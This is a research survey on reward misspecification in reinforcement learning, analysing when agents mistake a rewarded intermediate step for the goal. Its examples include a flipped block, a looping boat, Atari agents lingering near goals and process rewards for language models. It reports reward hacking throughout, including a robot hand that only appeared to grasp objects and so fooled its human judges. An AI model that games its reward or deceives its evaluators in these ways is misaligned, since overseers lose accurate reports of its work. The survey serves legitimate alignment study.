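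The two accounts differ on what the reward was for. Krakovna and colleagues present the height of the bottom face as a faulty description of the final outcome, a stacked block. Popov and colleagues, who ran the experiment, describe it as part of the reward for grasping. Their account is the better guide, and it implies that the flip occurred because the reward mismeasured an intermediate step. They mention the flip only briefly, with a video, and do not report how many agents did it.

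### The staged rewards that worked

Popov and colleagues compared four rewards, training ten agents on each. The results below are for episodes that began with both bricks on the table.

| Reward | What it pays for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | 1 while the bricks are stacked | No progress |
| Grasping and stacking | Also 0.25 while the brick is at least 3 cm above the table | Agents learned to grasp, but very slowly |
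| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Also 0.125 while the fingers are close to the brick | Agents learned to grasp much sooner but went no further |
| Full staged reward | Also amounts that rise as the fingers approach the brick, and as the held brick approaches its place on the other | Agents learned to stack |

In a test of the trained policies from 1,000 random starting positions, the arm stacked the bricks 95.5 percent of the time.

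The agents that learned to grasp but not to stack had probably just not discovered how to stack, though they look like examples of conflation. Agents without a reward for grasping did not stack either, so that reward cannot have been the obstacle. The reward in fact helped. When the researchers began some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, some of the agents rewarded for both grasping and stacking learned the whole task, while agents rewarded only for stacking still learned nothing.

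The full reward worked, even though it rewards the arm at every step for holding the brick, because it gives more for the finished stack. The arm receives at most 0.5 per step for holding a brick, and 1 for every remaining step once the bricks are stacked. Success does not end the episode, so the arm can keep the bricks stacked and collect that reward until time runs out. By contrast, the agent in the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues had to leave the terminal goal at once, and the CoastRunners agent could not keep finishing the same race.

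Two other failures came up during the design work. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to grip the brick in a way that made it hard to stack. In the other, the agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Popov and colleagues do not give the size of the rewards in that version. With the sizes in the table, holding on to the brick would have earned the agent less than stacking it. Suppose 50 steps remain and placing the brick takes 5 steps without reward. Stacking would earn 45 and holding on 12.5. An agent that held on would have failed to get past a temporary loss of reward to reach the policy that earns the most. If the reward for stacking was much smaller in the early version, or came only once, holding on may have earned the most.

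The researchers also trained agents without rewards for intermediate steps. They started episodes at points along a trained agent's successful attempts, so the new agent sometimes began close to the goal. A reward only for stacking was then enough, and all the agents learned the task within a million steps. This method removes the risk of rewarding the wrong intermediate step, but it requires a demonstration or a trained agent to supply the starting points.

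### Repeating a step and faking one

The boat did hit every target it scored for, so checking each hit would not have changed its score. The arm, however, was rewarded for grasping without grasping anything. It flipped the block, which would have earned nothing if the researchers had measured the block's height correctly.

CoastRunners meets three of the four requirements for a clear case of conflation, though it meets (a) only with a reservation. The targets lie along the route, so a boat that keeps reaching new ones is usually getting closer to the finish. But a player does not finish by hitting targets, and the lagoon was isolated, so its targets may have marked little progress even the first time. In the bicycle case, moving closer to the goal was a more direct step towards reaching it. CoastRunners meets (b) and (c) more clearly, because the game awarded points for each hit whether or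 not the boat finished, and the agent kept collecting them instead of completing the course.

The evidence is weakest for (d). The loop earned more than a normal race, so the score favoured circling and is a likely cause of it. This does not show that the same agent would have finished the race under another reward.

The grid version gives better evidence on (c), because the hidden score directly measures how little progress the agents made. It also gives some evidence on (d), since Çağatan and Zhao found that the gap between the two scores appeared only after training on the visible reward. Training the same models on the hidden score would be a stronger test, because it would show whether they could learn to sail laps when rewarded for doing so.

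Some later accounts make the boat's reward sound more deliberate than it was. Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward, and Marklund and colleagues describe them as an incentive to complete laps quickly. By OpenAI's own account, the targets were how the game kept score. The researchers used that score as if it measured success in the race, and did not add a reward for intermediate steps.

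The flipped block fails requirement (a) and counts as a faulty measure. The researchers meant to reward grasping, which is a real step towards stacking, but they rewarded the arm for raising the block's bottom face. The arm could do that by turning the block over, which brought it no closer to its place on the other block. The remedy fits this diagnosis, since the researchers could correct the reference point and still reward grasping. They kept a grasping reward in the final version, and the arm learned to stack.

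The agent that kept holding the brick instead of stacking it is a better example of conflation from the same experiment. It had really grasped the brick, and it received reward for holding it whether or not it stacked it. Popov and colleagues blame the grasping reward, but they report no comparison for that failure, so (d) rests on their judgement.

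## People who reward promising steps

In the cases so far, the reward came from a designer or a game. Many agents instead learn from people who watch and reward their behaviour, or who choose the better of two examples of it. Conflation can still arise without a written shaping reward, because people judge behaviour partly by where it seems to be leading.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant cannot tell from this choice alone whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them only for her health. If she likes them, it should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

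### Teaching a virtual dog

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* what people mean by the rewards they give. A teacher may intend a reward as an incentive, in which case she has to consider the total the learner could collect. Or she may intend it as a comment that the last action was right. Paths that return the learner to where it started can reveal which she intends, because a teacher who thinks in incentives would make sure that such a loop never earned a net reward.

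The experiment used a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The researchers asked 39 people to teach dogs to reach the house by the path and keep out of the garden. Each person watched 24 single moves, which covered every possible move on the grid, and was told that a different dog made each one. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

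A dog can return to where it started by walking up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden, and finally left. Four of these moves are correct, including the last one, which leaves the garden, and two are wrong. A teacher who gives 1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one would give the dog 2 per lap. The participants gave 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 gave a positive total. Most also said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they did not think the dog would find the loop unpleasant.

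People differed in what they rewarded. One group of 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, so their rewards reflected how good each action was. Another 17 rewarded any step on the path, even one that led away from the house. A dog could keep earning rewards from this second group just by walking back and forth on the path. Most of this group had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they probably understood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

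People kept rewarding the steps even after the dog seemed to know the way. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight days, without knowing that the researchers had scripted its progress. On the last day, after two perfect days, the dog walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net reward. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated this with 41 people and seven perfect days in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The average net reward for the loop fell to 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants reduced their rewards for steps along the path but did not stop giving them.

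### Dogs that could learn

Because the dog was scripted, it could not take advantage of its teacher. In three further experiments, with 180 people in each, Ho and colleagues replaced it with learning programs. Each person trained one of six programs for ten days, with up to ten steps a day. Two treated a reward as evidence of what the teacher thought was correct. The other four tried to collect as much reward as possible, as ordinary reinforcement learning agents do.

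People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two that treated rewards as comments consistently went on into the house. The reward-maximising programs tended to stay outside, where they could keep earning rewards for steps. The same happened when the learner appeared on screen as a four-year-old boy who had to walk to the bathroom without dirtying the carpet.

In the first of these experiments, people had less success teaching reward-maximising programs that planned ahead than those that learned by trial and error. The planners were better at finding the loop, much as a far-sighted agent has more reason to circle the lagoon in CoastRunners. Teachers gave the planners slightly more reward for intermediate steps than they gave the trial-and-error learners, and did not cut these rewards in response to the looping.

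The researchers also tried simulated teachers. One gave a large reward for entering the house by the path, punished steps backwards or into the garden, and gave nothing for ordinary progress. All six programs learned the task from it. Another teacher also rewarded steps along the path and out of the garden, and it succeeded mainly with the two programs that treated rewards as comments.

This is a clearer case of conflation than the bicycle or the boat. Walking along the path is a real step towards the house, people rewarded it whether or not the dog arrived, and the reward-maximising programs kept walking instead of going in. With simulated teachers, the same programs learned the task when nobody rewarded the intermediate steps, a comparison the older cases lack. The setting is artificial, however, because the researchers built a tiny world around a loop and gave the programs no incentive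 to enter the house beyond the teachers' rewards.

### Learning a reward from choices

Few people have the time to judge every action of an agent that trains for millions of steps. Researchers therefore often show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. They fit a reward function, usually a neural network called a *reward model*, to the answers and train the agent on it. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017.

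To fit it, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. They usually assume that people compare the total reward within each clip. If the totals are R(A) for clip A and R(B) for clip B, then

probability of choosing A = σ(R(A) − R(B))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If the totals are equal, people choose A half the time. They choose A 73 percent of the time if its total is ahead by 1, and 88 percent of the time if it is ahead by 2.

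*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* illustrates what this assumption leaves out with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot stands in the second square from the left in a corridor of seven squares, and the treasure is in the last square on the right. Each step earns a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure earns 10. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. The total reward is −1 for A and −2 for B, so by the formula people should choose A 73 percent of the time. But most people would surely prefer clip B, where the robot approaches the treasure.

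Marklund and Van Roy therefore assume that people add the value of the state in which the clip ends:

probability of choosing A = σ([R(A) + V(end of A)] − [R(B) + V(end of B)])

Clip B ends three steps from the treasure, in a state worth 10 − 3 = 7, so its score is −2 + 7 = 5. Clip A ends six steps away, in a state worth 4, and its score is 3. People now choose B 88 percent of the time.

V stands for what the person believes will follow, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks the robot can leave the corridor on the left and reappear on the right would believe that clip A ends one step from the treasure. For her, clip A scores −1 + 9 = 8, and she chooses it 95 percent of the time. She wants the same thing as everyone else but believes something different about the corridor.

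The usual formula has no separate term for the future. If researchers fit it to choices that people make in this way, they can only explain a preference for approaching the treasure by assigning extra reward to the squares near it.

### When the learned reward is the value function

Marklund and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the learned reward of every state can equal its value plus a constant, which means that β is 1 in the definition of conflation. The theorem concerns the shortest possible clips, which show a single step. Both clips in a pair start in the same state, so the reward of that state cancels out. The person's judgement then depends on the difference between the *values* of the two states where the clips end, while the formula that the researchers fit uses the difference between their *rewards*. With unlimited data, the fit makes the two differences equal. The constant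 is the same for every state as long as the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example, assuming that people's beliefs about value are correct. The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns a true average reward of −1, the worst possible. Theorem 1, which covered slight conflation, needed a very large reward M at the terminal goal and a very small probability ε of leaving the common state. Theorem 3 holds for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

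M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/15, the agent fails if M exceeds about 1.08. The terminal goal is worth the effort of reaching it only if M is greater than 1, so at this ε the agent fails in almost every case where the task is worth doing.

This can happen even when the person makes no mistakes. With the earlier values of about 16.8 for the instrumental goal and 18.9 for the terminal goal, she chooses moving on 89 percent of the time when asked whether an agent at the instrumental goal should stay or move on. The learned reward predicts her choices perfectly. But an agent trained on it earns 16.8 at every step it stays, and only about 2.1 per step if it keeps going round. She judged which state would be better to reach next, but the agent received her judgement as a reward it could collect repeatedly.

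Marklund and colleagues suggest that the same thing could happen with an agent that people want to shut down. If the learned reward credits steps towards shutdown, the agent may earn more by repeating those steps than by shutting down. This is a thought experiment, and it applies only if the agent can repeat the steps.

With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but they do not prove it. In the three-state example, a small enough share of value does no harm, so the outcome depends on how much value remains in the mixture.

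### How people actually choose

Both theorems depend on the assumption that people count the future when they compare clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested a closely related assumption on people. They ask the reader to compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall, moments before a crash, with one of a car that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The total reward within the clip is higher for the car about to crash, because the scrape lowers the other car's reward and the crash has not happened yet.

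Their alternative is that people compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. In a task without chance, a clip's regret is

V(start) − [R + V(end)]

where V is the value under the best policy. The regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best one available. The term in brackets is the score that Marklund and Van Roy use, so regret differs by taking account of where the clip began and by assuming that people know the correct values.

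The participants watched a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each square of road. The researchers first taught people the game, using dollars in place of rewards, and then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After they excluded people who had not understood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

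Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did. A plot of the choices suggests that people gave the change in value between the start and end of a clip about as much weight as the reward collected during it. Agents also performed better with reward functions fitted on the assumption that people choose by regret. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the results of the total-reward model, which produced policies worse than acting at random without that batch.

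This is good evidence that people take the future into account, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned. It does not show that they use exactly the formula in Theorem 2, but if the task involves no chance, the theorem also holds for people who compare regret. Both clips in each pair start in the same state, so V(start) cancels out, and comparing regret leads to the same choices as adding the value of the end state.

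### Mistaking advantage for reward

The usual method works better than one might expect, given that people seem to choose this way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people compare regret, a reward model fitted on the usual assumption learns the *optimal advantage* of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

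An agent rewarded with the exact advantage still does best by following the original best policy. It earns 0 at every step by always choosing the best action, and no policy can earn more. Using the advantage as the reward is the same as potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential. In a task without chance or discounting, a loop of six steps that each had an original reward of −1 therefore still gives the agent a total of −6.

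This seems to conflict with Theorem 2, where similar choices produce a reward that traps the agent. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues let the learned reward depend only on the state, so it has to express the person's approval of a step as a reward for being in the state the step leads to. The agent can keep collecting that reward by staying put. Knox and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well, so it can reward the agent for taking the step, and that reward does not continue if the agent stays put.

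In practice the fit is not exact, and even small errors can matter. When clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices, so the data do not determine that constant. If the fit adds 1.5 to every step, the six-step loop has a total reward of 3 instead of -6, and the agent gets the most reward by never finishing. The people who trained the virtual dog did something similar when they praised correct steps, giving a positive reward to steps whose advantage is 0.

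The constant can also mislead an agent when people really do compare total reward, without any conflation. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that choices based on total reward are the same whether every step in a task gives a reward of −1 or +1. If every step gives +1, the agent should avoid the goal for as long as it can. So when an agent trained on a learned reward never finishes its task, conflation is not necessarily the cause.

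To see how often the errors matter, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grid tasks, with simulated people who chose by regret. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in only 75 trials. In 73 of these, the difference depended on whether the learned reward contained a profitable loop, as they had predicted. The agent that treated the advantage as a reward never finished if there was such a loop, which did harm in tasks where finishing was best. If there was no loop, it finished even in tasks where carrying on was best.

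Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average, but they warn against relying on this. In another set of 30 grid tasks, agents that used the learned advantage as reward performed poorly if every clip stopped when the episode did, and better if some clips continued past the end with a reward of 0 for each extra step. The extra steps gave the fit a fixed reference point and brought the score of the best action in each state closer to 0.

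The analysis also applies to chatbots. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, including the original ChatGPT, developers treated each reply as a separate task and trained the model to give the reply with the highest score. A model trained this way has no incentive to prolong a conversation to collect more reward, even if raters favour replies that seem likely to help later in the conversation. If the scores are advantages, the reply with the highest score is also the best one for the whole conversation. That protection would be lost if developers trained the model on the sum of its scores over many turns.

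### Separating reward from value

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to people's choices, one for reward and one for value, and training the agent only on the reward function. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, they tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. One believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so they often chose differently.

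The method recovered their shared goal from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. That is a lot for 25 squares, and more than eight times as many as the delivery study collected from 50 people. Learning was even slower when the values were large compared with the rewards. The simulated people chose exactly as the fitted formula assumes, which real people may not do.

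The method can tolerate some wrong assumptions. If people compare only total reward, the fitted values can come out as zero and the reward is still correct. But if people compare regret and have mistaken beliefs about the environment, the method can learn the wrong reward, and so can the alternatives that Marklund and Van Roy considered.

The choice of clips can matter as much as the formula. Fitting two functions would not help with the comparisons in Theorem 2, because the reward cancels out of them and only the value is left. When both clips end in the same state, the value cancels out instead, so even the usual method can learn the reward correctly. In the simulations, such pairs also made learning faster. In the treasure corridor, a person could be shown a direct route and a roundabout route to the same square. She would prefer the direct route because it takes fewer steps, whatever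 she believes about the way from there to the treasure.

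## Atari agents that stopped short of the goal

Marklund and colleagues' main real examples of a learned reward that treats a means as an end come from two Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, an agent that was supposed to catch a suspect walked back and forth below the window where the suspect was hiding. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported both agents in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

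The labels in these two cases almost certainly came from a program that did not look ahead, so the foresight of human judges is probably not to blame.

### How the agents learned

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games with the score display blacked out and without the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. An expert game tester recorded three to nine demonstrations of each game, and the agent first learned to imitate them. It then played for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. After each round, an annotator compared pairs of clips of its play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and marked one as better or called a tie. These labels trained the reward model. The largest labeling schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them from before the main training.

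In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, and the researchers ran each of these conditions three times. In the other experiments, contractors compared the clips. They had the same kind of instructions as the raters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Those raters first played the game for five minutes, then chose the clip in which "better things happen", with the instruction to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip".

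Some runs added automatic labels by pairing each clip from the agent's earliest play with a random clip from the demonstrations and marking the expert's clip as better, regardless of what happened in either. The fullest schedule added 1,000 labels this way.

### What happened when the labels stopped

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from each game's best run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained while the labels were still coming in, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its true score plummeted.

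The researchers plotted this for one run per game and did not state the final scores. Their scores for other agents show roughly how many points an agent could lose. The agents in the last column trained on both the program's labels and the automatic ones, and they received new labels throughout training.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Agent trained on the game's score | Agent trained with continuing labels |
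|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

Ibarz and colleagues linked to videos of the failures but did not describe them. The accounts of the ladder and the window come from Marklund and colleagues, and neither paper explains what the agent did in Hero.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the expert played for about four minutes per demonstration and scored eleven times as much as the agents with continuing labels, so there must be a great deal to earn after the first key. Marklund and colleagues write that the key completes the level and ends the game. This would match their three-state example closely, but the scores suggest that this is a simplification. The comparison does not depend on this detail, because an agent can stay on the rung indefinitely but cannot keep picking up the same key.

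### Which labels trained the frozen models

Ibarz and colleagues do not directly state whether people or the program labelled the clips for the frozen models, but three details suggest that the program did. First, they chose the model from the "best seed", meaning the best of several runs that differed only in their random starting point, and they had only one human-labelled run. Second, they took the frozen models from successful runs, and in Montezuma's Revenge training had succeeded with the program's labels but failed with human labels. Third, in Private Eye, training on comparisons did serious damage unless it included the automatic labels, and the runs with human annotators did not include them.

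The annotators' foresight therefore cannot explain the ladder or the window. The program gave no credit for being close to a key. If neither clip contained any points, it recorded a tie, even if the agent was a step away from the key in one and wandering elsewhere in the other. Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues, in which the learned reward equals the value function, does not apply here because it assumes that people take the future into account when they choose.

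A conference reviewer of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* questioned whether the program was a reasonable approximation of a human. The difference between the program and a human helps in finding the cause of these failures, because the program's criterion is known exactly.

### How a reward can spread to the steps before it

Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped short because the predicted reward was badly timed. When they compared it with the game's score, the two generally agreed closely across spans of 1,000 steps but less closely across spans of 25. An agent can exploit this mismatch in games where it can repeatedly collect a badly timed reward.

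Each label covers a whole 25-step clip and does not identify which step earned the points. Suppose the agent always stands on the top rung one step before it picks up the key. Of the 25 possible clips that include the step on the rung, 24 also show the agent picking up the key. The labels therefore contain little evidence that the key, rather than the rung, earned the points. Even for a position five steps before the key, 20 of the 25 possible clips also show the agent picking it up.

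Suppose the reward model spreads a reward of 1 for the key evenly over five steps, the last of which is the pick-up. An agent that climbs straight to the key collects the correct reward of 1, but one that stands on the top rung for 25 steps collects 5. If no earlier agent had lingered there, the reward model would have had no label marking this as wrong.

Christiano and colleagues had noticed something similar in simulated robot tasks. Agents trained on 1,400 labels from a program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward might be better shaped, because it gave positive reward to "all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward". Marklund and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a learned reward can express value. The work does support that, but the labels depended only on the reward within each clip. A reward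 model can apparently learn some of a state's value even when the labels don't reflect anyone's foresight.

### Two other possible causes

The automatic labels could also have introduced foresight, though it would have been the expert's rather than an annotator's. They favoured the expert's clips whether or not any points were scored, so they gave credit to every stage of the expert's route. Where researchers used automatic labels, these made up 1,000 of the first 1,500 labels and 1,000 of the final 7,800. Their influence was probably greater than their share of the labels in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare and many of the program's comparisons were ties. The frozen model for Private Eye almost certainly learned from automatic labels, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge may have. Freezing models trained with and without these labels would show how much they mattered,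 but Ibarz and colleagues report no such comparison.

The reward model could also have been wrong about situations that the labels did not cover. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using labels based on the true reward. In one task, a simulated robot had to learn to run. The longer the original agent trained between batches of labels, the better it ran, but the worse new agents did when they trained on its frozen reward model. The researchers suspect that the clips had come to show mostly good running, which left the model inaccurate for agents that were still learning to run. This task had no intermediate step, like reaching a ladder, to confuse with the goal, so a frozen reward model can fail without that confusion.

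Their second task had two rooms, and the agent received reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, so the labels provided little information about it, and reward models that used a single neural network sometimes predicted high rewards there. Some new agents trained on these models did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network for Atari, but McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures there may have a different cause.

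The places where the Atari agents stopped suggest that the cause was timing rather than random error. A random error could produce a high reward anywhere in a game, but the top rung and the space below the window are both close to something that really scores. This is weak evidence because it rests on two cases that Marklund and colleagues picked to illustrate conflation.

The ladder case meets most of the four requirements for a clear instance of conflation, regardless of why the model rewarded the rung. Climbing is a real step towards the key. The agent's predicted reward rose while it failed to go on, so the model was presumably rewarding it for being on the ladder, although neither paper gives the reward for that position. The agent's score fell, so staying there hurt its performance in the game. The evidence on cause is less complete, because although agents with continuing labels did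 much better, those labels could have changed the whole reward function, and nobody tested removing only the reward for the rung.

### The jump that missed

The agent in Private Eye sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues infer that the learned reward function also rewarded "almost catching the suspect", and they treat this as separate from conflation.

Their distinction follows from what the agent achieved in each case. An agent below the window has completed a real step, because it can catch the suspect from there. A jump that misses brings the agent no closer to a catch, and it probably earned reward because it looks much like a successful jump. A reward model that could distinguish a catch from a near miss would stop rewarding missed jumps, but it might still reward waiting below the window.

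The two errors may nevertheless have the same cause. The program gave no credit for waiting or for missing, so both rewards must have come from the reward model. A successful jump and a failed one look alike until the last moment, and a model that times rewards badly could easily reward the part they share.

### What the human annotators rewarded

The runs with human labels are less well known, but they are better evidence that people's foresight can mislead an agent. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, agents scored clearly lower with human labels than with the program's labels. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the annotators' attempts to shape the reward.

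In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball, which is a means of scoring, than about scoring points. The agent could therefore sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Staying alive is also a means of scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

The annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had thought this guidance might help in games where the first points are hard to find. Instead it created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

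These preferences appeared even though the contractors had been told to judge only what they could see. The short clips may have contributed, since often nobody scores in 1.7 seconds of Pong, and an annotator who doesn't want to call a tie has to judge by something else. The wording of the instructions may have mattered too. In the version that Christiano and colleagues printed, the Breakout guide mentions hitting the ball before it mentions breaking the blocks. The Pong guide mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and not letting it past one's own paddle, so the annotators seem to have decided on their own to give hits extra weight there.

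Pong and Breakout come close to meeting all four requirements. The annotators rewarded a real step toward the goal for its own sake, and the agent sometimes gave up the ball to repeat that step. The program's labels provide a comparison without that preference. But there was only one human-labelled run to compare, and the annotators got 5 to 10 percent of their labels wrong. When the researchers added mistakes to the program's labels at similar rates, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes may therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but they are less likely to explain the failures in Pong and Breakout.

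Human judgement sometimes helped. In Beamrider, the agent did better with human labels than with the program's, and Christiano and colleagues found that people helped the agent learn Enduro by rewarding progress towards passing other cars. In Pong, the agent improved significantly when the annotators supplied more labels, despite their preference for hits.

### The endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues had already seen a different failure in Pong. They removed parts of their method one at a time to test which ones mattered. In one test, they collected all the labels, about 5,000, at the start of training. The labels came from a program that compared clips by game score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. With labels collected throughout training, the same method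 reached a score of about 20.

They explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent encountered changed as it learned. An untrained player presumably wins very few points, so the reward model would learn from early clips what losing a point looks like but little about winning one.

The rallies fail the four-part test at its first requirement. Avoiding lost points is part of what the score measures, and a designer would want it for its own sake. Nothing suggests that the reward model rewarded the agent for keeping the ball in play. A long rally was a way to avoid a penalty, and the reward model had not learned to reward any better outcome.

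An agent rewarded for every hit might play in much the same way, since a long rally contains many hits. The designer would need to reduce that agent's reward for hitting the ball, but for the agent that Christiano and colleagues describe, she would need the reward model to learn the missing reward for scoring. She could not tell from a video of the rally which change to make.

### What continuing feedback can and cannot fix

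Ibarz and colleagues found *persistent* reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. When they kept adding labels, an agent's score sometimes fell temporarily as its predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

The correction works because the agent's new habits appear in the clips. If the agent spends its time on the top rung, some clips show it standing there without scoring. The program rates such a clip equal to any other clip without points and below any clip with points. The reward model can match these labels only by lowering its reward for the rung.

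This takes time, because the annotator sees less than 1 percent of the agent's play. The full schedule averaged about 13 pairs, or 25 clips, per round. A habit that filled a tenth of the agent's time would appear in two or three of those clips. Human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds, so an agent could exploit an error for over a million steps before anyone corrected it.

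Such a delay does no harm in a video game. But *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that this kind of feedback is "only reactive", because people can judge only what has already happened. If an outcome must never occur, the reward model has to be right about situations the agent has not yet encountered.

Continuing feedback can also hide a faulty reward. The original agent may play well because the labels corrected each error as it arose, even though a new agent could not learn the game from the finished reward model. McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend regularly testing reward models by training new agents from scratch. Researchers can also examine the reward model directly, but *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that its techniques for doing so may miss problems and give a false sense of security.

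More labels do not help if the annotator wants the wrong thing, such as hits rather than points, because each comparison teaches the reward model that preference more precisely. Ibarz and colleagues apparently do not count the human-labelled failures as persistent reward hacking. Under the usual broad definition, however, an agent that drops the ball to get an easy hit is reward hacking, and annotators kept giving feedback throughout those runs.

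Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, this made it hard for the reward model to learn that rescuing divers and bringing them to the surface is worth much more than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to resurface. It scored about 500 with continuing labels from the program, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues also blame their decision to hide the end of each game from the agent and substitute a small penalty, which the agent could offset by staying underwater and shooting for longer. This was not conflation, because shooting enemies earns points in its own right.

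Finally, human feedback cannot correct an error that the evaluators don't see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the people judging it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

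## Language models paid for each reasoning step

Language models usually work through a mathematics problem in writing before they give an answer. The simplest way to train them is to give a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A *process reward* goes to each step of the reasoning instead. A second network, the *process reward model* or scorer, reads the solution up to the latest step and rates that step. A formula then combines the ratings into the training reward.

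Researchers expected rewarding each step to help for the same reason that shaping rewards help. A single score for a thirty-step solution doesn't show where it went wrong, and on a hard problem almost every attempt may score 0. Models that score steps had also proved good at choosing among finished solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested its scorer on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 1,024 answers to each problem from the model Deepseek-7B. A single answer was right 42.4 percent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 percent, and the answer whose steps the scorer rated best 62.6 percent.

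A step's rating can measure either whether the step is correct or how likely the model is to reach the right answer from it. People can mark each step as correct or incorrect, but this is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used collection of such marks, PRM800K, has 800,000 of them and covers only 12,000 problems. Other researchers produce ratings automatically by having a model complete the solution several times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that such a rating estimates future success, as a value function does. A developer who rewards every step with it is rewarding value, which is very close to conflation as Marklund and colleagues define it.

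### Sum, average and minimum

A model that writes its own solution also chooses the number of steps, so it matters a lot how the formula treats extra steps. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five good steps, each rated 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Twenty trivial steps, each rated 0.8 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three right steps (1) and one wrong (0) | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
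| The same solution with the right steps split into nine | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |

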